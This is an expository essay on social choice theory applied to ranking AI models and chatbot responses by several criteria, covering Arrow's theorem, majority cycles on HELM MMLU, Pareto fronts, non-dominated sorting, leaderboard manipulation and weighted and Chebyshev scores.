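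Universal domain is compulsory in elections because officials can't reject a ballot for its unusual opinions. But criteria rank models by measurements, which often follow a pattern. For instance, larger models tend to be more accurate and slower. A rule that works whenever the pattern holds may be good enough, though a new model could break the pattern.

Independence matters a lot if developers can add entries to a leaderboard. When nobody can manipulate the list, the Borda count has a reasonable defence. If the scores are unavailable, the number of outputs ranked between A and B roughly indicates how far apart they are. R5's higher accuracy is also some evidence that R1 is inaccurate. The defence fails if the extra entries are near-copies of each other, because the number of outputs in between then measures only how many copies someone has submitted.

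Weak Pareto is hard to reject as long as the list of criteria is complete. A public leaderboard needs a full ranking, but a chatbot has to send only one response, so the others don't need to be ordered. A reviewer can also avoid Arrow's impossibility result by leaving some pairs unranked, as Pareto ranking does, or by using the size of score differences. Rodemann and Blocher (2024) observe in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* that benchmark designers usually aim for a complete ranking despite Arrow's theorem.

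### How common are cycles on a real benchmark?

Arrow's theorem guarantees that voting among criteria will fail for some sets of scores, but not that such failures are common. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for them in HELM MMLU. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and HELM is an evaluation framework that records the accuracy, speed and length of models' answers. The data cover 23 models, the newest from early 2024.

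In formal logic, three models form the same pattern as R1, R2 and R3.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Shorter times and answers count as better. In formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. This cycle is a little artificial because GPT-3.5 would not beat GPT-4 without its advantage in length, which is about a sixth of a byte in answers that are usually a single letter. No user would care about this difference, but a vote counts it as much as a lead of 25 percentage points in accuracy. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

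They also tested the average of a model's ranks on the three metrics, which gives the same order as the Borda count. For each subject, they ranked the 15 most accurate models, added one more and checked whether any two of the original 15 had changed places. At least one pair had in 44 subjects. In world history, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered only Claude's rank on time.

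In the same paper, Gordienko and colleagues nevertheless found that majority voting usually gives a consistent ranking. They combined each of 83 sets of models with each of 42 sets of metrics in each subject, which gave 198,702 cases, called profiles. Majority voting was consistent in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% when every metric ranked the models at random.

These results are compatible because they measure different things. A subject counted towards the 51 if a search found even one cycle. The search tried all 20 trios from a list of six metrics, and 22 models form 1,540 trios, so a subject had about 30,000 chances to produce a cycle. The 93.65% is an average over profiles, most of which have only three, four or five models, and inconsistency becomes more likely as the number of models grows.

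| Models | Metrics | Consistent on HELM MMLU | Consistent with random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 98.34% | 94.44% |
| 5 | 3 | 94.03% | 67.57% |
| 9 | 3 | 80.00% | 14.20% |
| 9 | 4 | 58.48% | 0.03% |

With three models and three metrics, fewer than 2% of profiles contain a cycle. At that rate, 1,540 trios of models would still produce about 25 cycles. The rows for nine models rely on a single hand-picked set, so they indicate the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. With four metrics, two-against-two ties can also make the result inconsistent.

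The choice of metrics also raises the 93.65% figure. Four of the six metrics in this part of the study are versions of accuracy that differ mainly in how much stray text or formatting they allow. In 32 of the 42 metric sets, these accuracy metrics outnumber the metrics for time and length, so accuracy has most of the votes and usually determines the result.

### Single-peaked rankings

Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting works whenever the rankings are *single-peaked*. This means that the outputs can be arranged along a line so that, for every criterion, one output ranks highest and the outputs on each side of it rank lower the further away they are. Rankings of models might be single-peaked when the models are arranged by size. The smallest model would rank highest on speed, a large one might rank highest on accuracy, and on both criteria the other models would rank steadily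 lower with distance from the top one.

Majority voting gives a full ranking when the number of criteria is odd and their rankings are single-peaked along a shared left-to-right order of the outputs. If the criteria are sorted by the positions of their top-ranked outputs, the middle criterion's top output beats every other output. The middle criterion and every criterion after it rank this output above any output to its left, and together they are more than half of the criteria. The same argument works for outputs to its right, using the middle criterion and those before it. Once this output is removed, the rankings of the remaining outputs are still single-peaked, so repeating the argument gives second place, then third, and so on.

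Rankings of three outputs are single-peaked exactly when at least one output never comes last, because that output can be placed in the middle of the line. In the medicines question, R3 is last of the three on safety, R1 on accuracy and R2 on usefulness, so no arrangement makes the rankings single-peaked, which is why a cycle was possible.

Gordienko and colleagues checked for single-peakedness and two other sufficient conditions. *Group separability* means that any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks the first group entirely above or entirely below the second. Under the strictest condition, any two metrics order at most one pair of models differently. With three metrics, the results depended heavily on which three were used.

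| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100.00% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, time and length | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The last row is closest to a real conflict between criteria, since in the other two rows the versions of accuracy can outvote the other criteria. Even there, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in about four out of five profiles. The conditions can also hold when the metrics disagree about the winner. Accuracy, time and length each had a different best model in 760 profiles, and 256 of these still met at least one condition.

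Single-peakedness prevents contradictions in the vote, but the resulting ranking can still be bad because the vote ignores the size of every difference. On questions about human ageing, the criteria's rankings of GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4 are single-peaked, and majority voting puts the November 2023 version of GPT-4 last even though it has the highest accuracy, 85.7%. GPT-3.5, with 76.2% accuracy, finishes above it because it answers 0.09 seconds faster and its answers are about a hundredth of a byte shorter.

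### From a cycle to a shortlist

None of these conditions is necessary for a consistent result, so a benchmark that fails them all may still have a usable ranking. For such cases, *Beyond Arrow* recommends a sequence of fallback steps:

1. Run the majority vote and check whether the results form a consistent ranking. If they do, report it.
2. If they don't, look for a model that beats every other model.
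3. If no such model exists, find the smallest group in which every member beats every model outside it. Report this group, known as the *Smith set*, as a shortlist, together with the conflicting results inside it. Choose from the shortlist by whatever matters most in the application, such as accuracy.

Gordienko and colleagues tried this on HELM MMLU, with accuracy, time and length as the criteria, and on PMLB and OpenML, two collections of results for conventional machine-learning classifiers.

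| Data | Profiles | A sufficient condition holds | Consistent ranking | One model beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | 4,731 | 3,081 | 3,825 | 3,965 |
| PMLB | 63 | 17 | 51 | 60 |
| OpenML | 80 | 4 | 40 | 61 |

OpenML is the hardest case because its metrics trade off accuracy against two measures of computing time. Only 4 of its 80 datasets meet a condition, but half give a consistent ranking and 61 have a clear winner. In 18 of the 19 without one, the Smith set is smaller than the full list.

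The winner may also depend on which exam questions are used. When Gordienko and colleagues drew new samples from the MMLU questions, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of samples on average, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6%. These averages cover only the profiles that had a consistent ranking before resampling.

In the medicines question, the steps produce a shortlist of R1, R2 and R3. Each beats R4 and R5 by majority, but none beats both of the others. A reviewer who puts safety first would then choose R1. R4 is on the Pareto front but drops out because it loses to each of the three on two criteria, sometimes by a single point. Majority voting doesn't take into account that R4 has no serious weakness. A safety reviewer may well consider R4 the best of the five, so a majority shortlist shouldn't be the only filter.

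### New entrants and rigged leaderboards

Conflict between criteria can create cycles and also makes overall rankings fragile. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat tasks as voters and prove a version of Arrow's theorem for benchmarks that use only rankings. In their worked example with nine tasks, two models tie for first place with ten wins each. The tie breaks when another model is added, because one of the leaders beats it on all nine tasks and the other on only six. Like R5, the added model changes which model wins even though it has no prospect of winning itself.

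Zhang and Hardt then measured the problem on existing benchmarks. Their *diversity* score is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings look random. *Sensitivity* is the largest change they could produce in the overall ranking without changing how any one task ranks the models. For eleven benchmarks that count wins, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the set of other models that, when added, would most change the order of that top fifth. In more than half of these benchmarks, at least one top model moved by at least half the length of the top-fifth ranking.

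Benchmarks with more diversity were also more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.61 for the benchmarks that count wins and 0.96 for seven that average scores. A benchmark made of one task copied many times would be perfectly stable, but the copies would add no information.

The 0.96 needs careful reading because, for benchmarks that average scores, the test replaced correct answers with random ones on as many as 99% of a task's examples, or sometimes more. In principle this preserves the order of the models on that task, but it shrinks the differences between them until the task hardly affects the average. The test therefore shows how much a ranking depends on the weight of each task, which is a less surprising form of instability. With at least half of the examples in every task left unchanged, one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still move by 45% of the ranking's length. All these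 figures are worst cases that an algorithm searched for, and ordinary changes would affect the rankings less.

A developer can also move a model up a leaderboard by training it on the test questions. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to cheat on to put a given model first. They assumed that training on a task raises the model's score on that task to 100% and leaves its other scores unchanged. The table gives the median over all models. *Mean win rate*, the share of rivals that a model beats on a task, averaged over tasks, produces the same ranking as the Borda count when there are no ties.

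| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Majority voting | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

An average is easy to rig because a few perfect scores can make up for mediocre results elsewhere. To finish first on mean win rate, by contrast, a typical model has to overtake its rivals on almost every task. Finding the smallest set of tasks that would put a model first is also NP-hard under mean win rate and the Borda count, so no known method solves every case quickly. In practice this offers little protection, since standard software found exact answers for both benchmarks. Strong models also need to train on far fewer tasks than the median suggests. On MMLU, three of the 22 models (14%) could finish first under the average score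 by training on five subjects or fewer.

The rule that best resists training on the test is thus among the most vulnerable to new entrants. HELM originally used mean win rate but switched to average scores for a 2025 leaderboard, partly because its rankings depended on which models were compared. Gordienko and colleagues mention this dependence but don't calculate how many extra models a developer would need to submit to rank first. On a leaderboard that accepts thousands of uploads, submitting weaker copies of one's own model could take much less effort than training on 22 of the 24 tasks.

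## How does a Pareto ranking order outputs?

Pareto ranking avoids majority cycles but leaves many pairs of outputs unranked. People who use it often still want a place for every output, so they usually apply *non-dominated sorting*, which divides the outputs into a series of fronts.

### Sorting into fronts

1. Compare every pair of outputs and record which one, if either, dominates the other.
2. Put every output that no other output dominates into front 1.
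3. Set front 1 aside. Among the outputs that remain, find those that no other remaining output dominates, and put them into front 2.
4. Repeat until no outputs are left.

The procedure is best known from NSGA-II, which Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) introduced in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*. NSGA-II searches for good designs by imitating evolution. In each round it creates variations on the current candidates, pools them with the originals, and keeps half of the pool, taking candidates from front 1 first, then front 2, and so on.

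For each candidate, Deb and colleagues store the number of others that dominate it and a list of those it dominates, to avoid repeating comparisons.

| Response | Number that dominate it | Responses it dominates | Front |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0 | none | 1 |
| R2 | 0 | R5 | 1 |
| R3 | 0 | none | 1 |
| R4 | 0 | R5 | 1 |
| R5 | 2 | none | 2 |

The four responses with a count of 0 form front 1. Removing R2 lowers R5's count from 2 to 1, and removing R4 lowers it to 0, so R5 enters front 2.

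With $N$ outputs and $M$ criteria, there are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, each needing at most $M$ score comparisons. For 1,000 outputs and three criteria, that is up to about 1.5 million comparisons. A naive version that restarts the comparisons for every front could need about a billion if each front held a single output. *Merge Non-Dominated Sorting Algorithm for Many-Objective Optimization* (2018) gives the growth rates as $MN^2$ for NSGA-II and $MN^3$ for its predecessor. The faster method needs more memory, since its lists may need an entry for every pair.

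*Hybridizing Non-dominated Sorting Algorithms* (2017) describes a faster divide-and-conquer approach that dates back to 1975. Later versions sort $N$ outputs on $M$ criteria in time proportional to $N(\log N)^{M-1}$. The approach helps most with many outputs and few criteria. The extra speed matters little to someone reviewing a few hundred chatbot responses, because scoring them takes far longer than sorting them.

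When the last front to be admitted is too big for the remaining places, NSGA-II keeps the candidates whose scores are farthest from their neighbours'. Candidates with the highest or lowest score in the front on any criterion get priority. If NSGA-II had to keep three of the five responses, it would drop R5 and then R4, which has middling scores on every criterion. This suits a search that needs varied designs to build on, but it would be a poor way to shorten a list of medical answers, because R4 is the only response on the front without a serious weakness.

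### What front numbers add

When two candidates have different front numbers, Deb and colleagues prefer the one with the lower number. This turns the fronts into a total order with ties, in which R1, R2, R3 and R4 share first place and R5 comes last. But neither R1 nor R3 dominates R5. The front numbers still place both above R5, although the scores don't show that a point of accuracy matters less than what R1 gains elsewhere.

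An output's front number is the length of the longest chain of dominance that ends with it. R5 has the number 2 because R2 and R4 are on the list, and we can't use either to compare R5 with R1. Suppose the chatbot also produces two slightly more useful variants of R1, with scores of (9, 3, 7) and (9, 3, 8). The better variant dominates the other, which dominates R1, so R1 falls to front 3. R5 stays in front 2 because it is more accurate than both variants. R5 now ranks above R1, although their scores haven't changed.

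Ranking by front number meets every condition in Arrow's theorem except independence, so the theorem implies that the order of two outputs must sometimes depend on which others are on the list.

The defect does little harm in an evolutionary search, because a wrongly discarded candidate is one of hundreds and the next round may produce something similar. It is more serious in a published ranking, because no later round can correct it and readers will probably take "second front" to mean "worse than everything in the first".

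### Reporting the partial order

The alternative is to report only the two cases of dominance and leave the other eight pairs unranked. Five responses can be ordered in 120 ways without ties. R5 has to come below both R2 and R4, which happens in a third of those orders, so 40 complete rankings are compatible with the partial order.

| Response | Highest possible place | Lowest possible place |
|---|---|---|
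| R1 | 1 | 5 |
| R2 | 1 | 4 |
| R3 | 1 | 5 |
| R4 | 1 | 4 |
| R5 | 3 | 5 |

R5 is last in 24 of the 40 rankings, fourth in 12 and third in 4. Front numbers allow only the 24, and so exclude 16 rankings that the scores leave open. (Reading the counts as likelihoods would need the further assumption that all 40 rankings are equally probable.)

A table like this is less satisfying than a ranked list, but it shows that the scores alone determine little of the ranking. R1 could be the best or the worst response, depending on how much each criterion matters.

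Another advantage of the first front is that it doesn't depend on the order of comparisons, which can determine the winner of a majority vote. The economist Charles Plott called a method of choice *path independent* if choosing from separate batches and then among the survivors gives the same result however the options are divided. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plott's analysis shows that ties need not be transitive for a method to be path independent, as long as "better than" is. If one reviewer took R1 and R5 and another took R2, R3 and R4, every response would survive its batch, and R5 would drop out in the final comparison. A different split might eliminate R5 earlier, but the first front would be the same. Batches can't be used in this way to number the later fronts, since R5 would be in the first front of its batch with R1.

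### Rescaling and duplicating criteria

Dominance depends only on the order of the outputs on each criterion. Burlacu (2022), in *Rank-based Non-dominated Sorting*, therefore replaces scores with positions in that order. His method sorts the outputs on the first criterion, using the other criteria to break ties, and then re-sorts the list on each of the other criteria. Outputs that tie in a later sort keep the order they already had.

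| Response | Place on safety | Place on accuracy | Place on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| R2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| R3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| R4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| R5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

R2 and R5 both score 3 on usefulness, but R2 keeps the earlier place because it was ahead on safety. One output dominates another exactly when it is placed earlier in every column, so R2 and R4 both dominate R5. The exception is a pair with identical scores on every criterion, because the sort places one before the other even though neither dominates. Burlacu recommends handling such duplicates separately.

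Since the places contain all the information that dominance needs, a reviewer can stretch or compress the scale of any criterion without affecting the result. If $f$ is a function that always gives a higher value for a higher score, then

$$f(a_k) \ge f(b_k) \iff a_k \ge b_k$$

and every comparison comes out as before. Totals are not so robust. The table below shows what happens to them under two ways of regrading safety, with $s$ for the original score. Both keep 0 at 0 and 10 at 10, and both preserve the order. The last column leaves the scale alone but counts safety twice.

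| Response | Original total | Safety regraded as $s^2/10$ | Safety regraded as $\sqrt{10s}$ | Safety counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 18 | 17.1 | 18.5 | 27 |
| R2 | 18 | 15.6 | 19.7 | 24 |
| R3 | 18 | 15.9 | 20.5 | 21 |
| R4 | 15 | 12.5 | 17.1 | 20 |
| R5 | 12 | 9.5 | 14.1 | 17 |

The first regrading puts R1 on top and the second puts R3 on top. It is hard to say which total is right, because a reviewer who marks safety out of 10 rarely has a reason to believe that the step from 3 to 6 is the same size as the step from 6 to 9. Dominance gives the same two results in every column.

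Regrading is guaranteed to leave dominance unchanged only if it applies to every output and keeps different scores different. If a harsh reviewer scored R2 and a lenient one scored R5, the difference in strictness can affect whether one response dominates the other. Merging scores can also change the result. Suppose the reviewer reduces each score to a pass at 5 or above and a fail below. R4 is the only response that passes on all three criteria, so it now dominates the other four, including three that were previously incomparable with it.

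Counting a criterion twice can't affect dominance, because it only repeats a condition that the definition already includes. The second version can use a different scale, as long as it orders every pair in the same way. This is an advantage for benchmarks that include several versions of one metric, like the four measures of accuracy that had the most influence on the majority votes on HELM MMLU. But a version that orders some pairs differently can change which outputs dominate others. If a second accuracy test put R5 slightly ahead of R4, R4 would no longer dominate R5. Dominance is lost in this way more often as the number of criteria grows.

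In some cases, repetition ought to count. Suzuki (2026), in *Aggregating Rankings of Coalitions to Rank Individuals*, points out that if each ranking comes from a separate dataset, such as a different year's results, many rankings that agree are better evidence than one. Three independent safety tests that all favour R1 over R3 should make a reviewer more confident that R1 is safer, but a dominance comparison gives the same result with three agreeing tests as with one. The remedy is to combine the tests into a single, more reliable safety score before comparing the responses.

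### Sen's Pareto extension rule

A developer who insists on a verdict for every pair could fill the gaps with ties. Amartya Sen studied this idea in social choice theory as the *Pareto extension rule*:

$$A \text{ is at least as good as } B \iff B \text{ does not dominate } A$$

A Pareto ranking treats two outputs as equally good if neither dominates the other. This rule meets four of Arrow's five conditions. It meets only half of the fifth, social ordering, because it compares every pair of outputs but isn't always transitive.

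Sen's rule treats R1 as equally good as both R4 and R5, yet R4 dominates R5, so "equally good" isn't transitive. A leaderboard that gives each response a single score can't represent these comparisons. "Better than" is still transitive, and economists call a ranking with this property *quasi-transitive*.

The three ways of using dominance differ only in how they treat the gaps.

| Method | R1 and R5 | R1 and R4 | R4 and R5 |
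|---|---|---|---|
| Front numbers | R1 higher | Tied | R4 higher |
| Pareto extension rule | Tied | Tied | R4 higher |
| Partial order | Unranked | Unranked | R4 higher |

A reviewer gets the same shortlist, R1 to R4, with any of the three. The choice matters when somebody uses the verdicts in further calculations, such as averaging them or training a model on them, because a tie counts as data and an unranked pair does not.

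Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, shows that there are few alternatives to the rules in the last two rows of the table. Suppose a rule has to work for every possible combination of rankings, compare each pair independently of other outputs, treat all criteria alike, rank A above B whenever A dominates B, and count A as at least as good as B whenever no criterion puts A lower. If the rule must also rank or tie every pair, with a transitive "better than", it can only be the Pareto extension rule, a result that Sen published in 1970. If it may leave pairs unranked but has to be fully transitive, it can only be the partial order. A reviewer who finds Pareto ranking too indecisive therefore has to treat some criteria as more important than others, use the size of score differences, or let other outputs influence the comparison.

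Suzuki recently extended Sen's rule to cases where each indicator ranks groups but the aim is to rank their members. A research ranking might order teams of co-authors, for example. For each indicator, his method first ranks individuals by how many of the top-placed groups they belong to, using the next level of groups to break ties. It then treats two people as equal unless one dominates the other across the indicators. In his example, the research indicator ranks three academics in the order 1, 3, 2, and the teaching indicator ranks them 3, 2, 1. Academic 3 is better than academic 2, but academic 1 is tied with both, the same pattern as R4, R5 and R1. Ties are therefore not transitive, as in Sen's original setting. Suzuki proves that several more ambitious ways of combining such rankings are impossible and presents Sen's approach as a workable alternative.

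### Every criterion has a veto

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, Allan Gibbard first worked out the consequences of giving up transitive ties in a term paper for a seminar that Arrow, Sen and the philosopher John Rawls taught at Harvard in 1968–69. He eventually published the result as *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard, 2014).

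Gibbard's theorem concerns any rule that keeps Arrow's requirements except that ties need not be transitive. Translated from voters to criteria, it states that every such rule has an *oligarchy*, a group of criteria with two powers:

- If every criterion in the group puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- If even one criterion in the group puts A above B, the overall ranking can't put B above A.

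The second power is a veto. An oligarchy can have a single member, who is then a dictator, which Arrow's conditions rule out. Under the Pareto extension rule, every criterion belongs to the oligarchy.

Weymark derives the veto from the smallest decisive group, where a group of criteria is decisive if the rule always follows it when all its members rank two responses the same way. Suppose this group consists of safety, accuracy and usefulness, and the rule ranks R1 above R5 even though R5 is more accurate. Suppose also that a response W scores (4, 3.5, 2). R5 beats W on all three criteria, so the rule ranks R5 above W, and therefore R1 above W. But W is more accurate than R1 (3.5 against 3), so the rule has put safety and usefulness ahead of accuracy. As in the proof of Arrow's theorem, criteria that can prevail over the rest on one pair of responses can do so on every pair. Safety and usefulness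 would then be decisive on their own, which contradicts the assumption that the smallest decisive group has three members, so the rule can't rank R1 above R5.

Arrow's proof shrinks a decisive group of criteria to a single criterion. One step infers that R1 is above R3 because R1 is tied with R2 and R2 is above R3. This inference is invalid when ties aren't transitive, so the shrinking can stop at a group of several criteria.

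Weymark proves a corresponding theorem for rankings that may leave pairs unranked, in which a conflict between two members of the oligarchy leaves the pair unranked instead of tied. He also describes a trade-off in which the rule can rank fewer pairs as more members share the power. This trade-off is easy to see among the five responses if the reviewer applies dominance only to the criteria with a veto.

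| Criteria with a veto | Pairs with one response above the other |
|---|---|
| Safety | 9 of 10 |
| Safety and accuracy | 4 of 10 |
| Safety, accuracy and usefulness | 2 of 10 |

(On safety alone, the tenth pair is the tie between R4 and R5.)

*Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (Gibbard, 2014) calls such an oligarchy "vastly unsatisfactory", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that relaxing transitivity in this way is not a promising escape from Arrow's theorem. Both are about collective decisions by people. But when ranking by criteria, a reviewer sometimes wants a criterion to have a veto. R3 is six points less safe than R1, so accuracy and usefulness alone are not enough to conclude that R3 is better.

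The veto applies however small or unimportant the difference is. In the formal logic results from HELM MMLU, GPT-3.5's marginally shorter answers would be enough on their own to keep the far more accurate GPT-4 from ranking above it. A reviewer can avoid this absurd result by leaving length off the list of criteria. The problem remains for R1 and R5, though, because accuracy clearly belongs on the list. A one-point lead in accuracy doesn't outweigh the other response's leads of four points in safety and three in usefulness, but it still keeps that response from ranking higher.

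## What does a weighted score assume?

Under Pareto ranking, a one-point lead in accuracy is enough to stop R1 from ranking above R5. A weighted sum avoids this by counting the size of every lead. The reviewer chooses a weight $w_k$ for each of the $m$ criteria, multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results:

$$V(A) = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_m a_m$$

Suppose safety has a weight of 0.5, accuracy 0.3 and usefulness 0.2. R1 then scores 6.6, R2 6.3, R3 5.1, R4 5.0 and R5 4.3. R5 gains 0.3 points on R1 for accuracy but loses 2.0 for safety and 0.6 for usefulness.

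### The case for one score

A chatbot has to send the user one response, so declining to rank R1 and R3 only passes the choice to someone else or leaves it to chance. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, similarly argues that a researcher who must decide which of two scientific theories to work on needs a ranking, although a teacher can cover both in one course.

Weights also make the trade-off explicit. With the weights above, one point of safety is worth 2.5 points of usefulness, and a pharmacist who thinks that is too low can object. An overall pick also involves a trade-off, but the record doesn't show it.

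A total score can also be broken down by criterion. Harman and Scheuerman's *Multi-Criteria Model Comparison for Large Language Models* ranks 67 models from HELM by adding up their Borda points on eight criteria. Llama 2 came first on accuracy but seventh overall, 72 points behind the leader, Cohere Command beta. Calibration and summarisation account for 65 of those points, and Llama 2 had no scores on either, so its low place is mostly due to missing data.

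Mathematically, anyone who chooses consistently behaves as if they had a single score. If a reviewer can rank or tie every pair on a finite list, and her ranking is transitive, she can score each output by counting how many outputs on the list it ties or beats. These scores reproduce her ranking, and economists call them a *utility function*. The result extends to every possible score vector if her preferences are also continuous, which means roughly that a tiny change in scores never suddenly reverses a preference. This doesn't show that her utility function is a weighted sum.

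### When do the criteria add up?

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the conditions for adding in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a standard text of decision analysis. An additive score has the form

$$V(A) = v_1(a_1) + v_2(a_2) + \dots + v_m(a_m)$$

where each $v_k$ converts scores on one criterion into value, possibly along a curve. The main condition is *preferential independence*. Take two outputs with the same score on some of the criteria. The reviewer's preference between them may depend on the criteria where they differ, but not on what the shared scores happen to be. If this holds for every group of criteria, if at least three criteria matter, and if her preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, then some additive score represents them. Two criteria need a further condition, because fixing one of them leaves nothing to trade off.

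The medicines question could easily break the condition. Suppose two responses both score 9 for accuracy, and the reviewer prefers (6, 9, 8) to (8, 9, 5) because the gain in usefulness is worth the loss in safety. If both scored 2 for accuracy, she might prefer (8, 2, 5) to (6, 2, 8), since people are more likely to act on a clear, practical answer and this one is mostly wrong. In an additive score, the shared accuracy term cancels out of each comparison. The first preference then requires

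$$v_S(6) + v_U(8) > v_S(8) + v_U(5)$$

and the second requires the opposite. No weights or curves can satisfy both. She might be able to repair this by redefining safety so that it covers the harm from following a wrong answer.

Choosing between policies requires a stronger condition, because a policy produces its responses at random. Suppose one policy's responses score 9 on both safety and accuracy half the time and 3 on both the other half. A second policy's responses always score 9 on one criterion and 3 on the other, and each criterion is equally likely to get the 9. If usefulness never varies, an additive utility has the same average for both policies, because each criterion has the same chance of scoring 9 or 3 under either policy. A reviewer who especially wants to avoid answers that are both unsafe and inaccurate would prefer the second policy, and no additive utility can represent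 that preference.

A weighted sum also requires every $v_k$ to be a straight line, so a one-point gain in safety must be worth the same from 2 to 3 as from 8 to 9.

### Weights depend on scales

Regrading safety as $s^2/10$ broke the three-way tie in R1's favour, because going from 3 to 6 now added 2.7 points and going from 6 to 9 added 4.5, instead of 3 each.

No single new weight can undo this. Multiplying the regraded safety scores by 2/3 makes R1 and R2 equal again, but making R2 and R3 equal takes a weight of 10/9. By contrast, marking safety out of 100 would be harmless, because the reviewer could divide the weight by ten. A safety weight of 0.5 therefore means little unless the reader knows the scale and what each step on it represents.

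The precision of a measurement can act as a hidden weight. In an example by Harman and Scheuerman, five models compete on several criteria. A criterion that ranks all five awards 1 to 5 points, while a pass-or-fail criterion awards 1 or 2. The first can separate two models by four points and the second by only one, although both officially count equally. Harman and Scheuerman regard this as a useful way for organisers to adjust a criterion's importance. But it loses the main advantage of explicit weights, which is that readers can see how much each criterion counts without studying the scoring rules.

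### Why no weights select R4

R4 is an *unsupported output*, meaning that it is on the Pareto front but no set of non-negative weights ranks it first. If the weights are scaled to add up to 1, R4's weighted score is always 5, because it scores 5 on every criterion. The scores of R1, R2 and R3 average 6 on each criterion, so their weighted scores also average 6, and at least one of them must be 6 or more.

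Geometry gives a more general explanation. Each response is a point in a space with one axis for each criterion. A policy that chooses at random among the responses has an average score vector somewhere between those points, and all such averages together form the *convex hull*, the shape that a tightly stretched skin would make around the points. For a given set of weights, the score vectors with equal weighted scores lie on a flat plane, and changing the weights tilts the plane. The winner is found where the plane first touches the hull as it slides inwards from the side of high scores. This is always at a corner, or along an edge or face that includes corners. R4 lies behind the triangle formed by R1, R2 and R3, whose centre is (6, 6, 6), so the plane reaches the triangle first however the reviewer tilts it.

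An output is unsupported if it is on the Pareto front but some mixture of the other outputs has a higher average score on every criterion. For example, a response that scores 5.9 on all three criteria can lose under all weights to three rivals that each score 3 on some criterion. Developers who train a model on a weighted sum also exclude such responses, which is harmless only if average scores matter more than the single response each user gets.

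An additive score can still rank R4 first. Suppose the reviewer adds up the reciprocals of the scores and prefers a lower total. R4 gets 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.600, while R1, R2 and R3 each get 1/9 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.611. R4 ranks first because reciprocals make improvements to low scores worth much more than improvements to high ones.

### Looking at the worst shortfall

A *Chebyshev score*, named after the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, drops addition altogether. The reviewer sets a target $t_k$ for each criterion and judges an output by its largest weighted shortfall, with smaller values better:

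$$C(A) = \max_k \; w_k (t_k - a_k)$$

With a target of 10 and a weight of 1 on every criterion, R4 comes first.

| Response | Safety shortfall | Accuracy shortfall | Usefulness shortfall | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| R2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| R3 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| R4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| R5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

In the table, R2 dominates R5, yet the two tie at 7 because the score counts only the worst shortfall. The usual fix is to add a small fraction of the total shortfall. With a fraction of 0.01, R2 gets 7.12 and R5 gets 7.18, and R4 still wins with 5.15.

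If the targets are higher than every available score, a Chebyshev score can select any output on the Pareto front. For example, setting each weight to 1 divided by R1's shortfall on that criterion gives weights of 1, 1/7 and 1/4, which select R1. All of R1's weighted shortfalls then equal 1, and another response could match that only by being at least as good as R1 on every criterion, which none is. The reviewer's judgement therefore still decides the result. If she lowers the target for usefulness from 10 to 7 and leaves the weights at 1, R2 overtakes R4 because R2's largest shortfall falls to 4. Unlike a minimum level, a Chebyshev score has no cut-off, so it can select a response that is unacceptable on some criterion if the other responses have worse scores.

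### Why Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out weighted sums

A weighted sum gives a complete and consistent ranking for any set of scores, respects unanimous criteria and has no dictator as long as at least two criteria have positive weights and their scales have no upper or lower limit. The order of two outputs depends only on their own scores. This looks like a counterexample to Arrow's theorem, but Arrow's rules may use only the order of the outputs on each criterion. Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's independence condition combines two requirements:

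- The overall order of A and B depends only on the scores of A and B.
- Regrading any criterion, in any way that preserves its order, leaves the overall ranking unchanged.

A weighted sum meets the first and breaks the second, as the regraded safety scores show.

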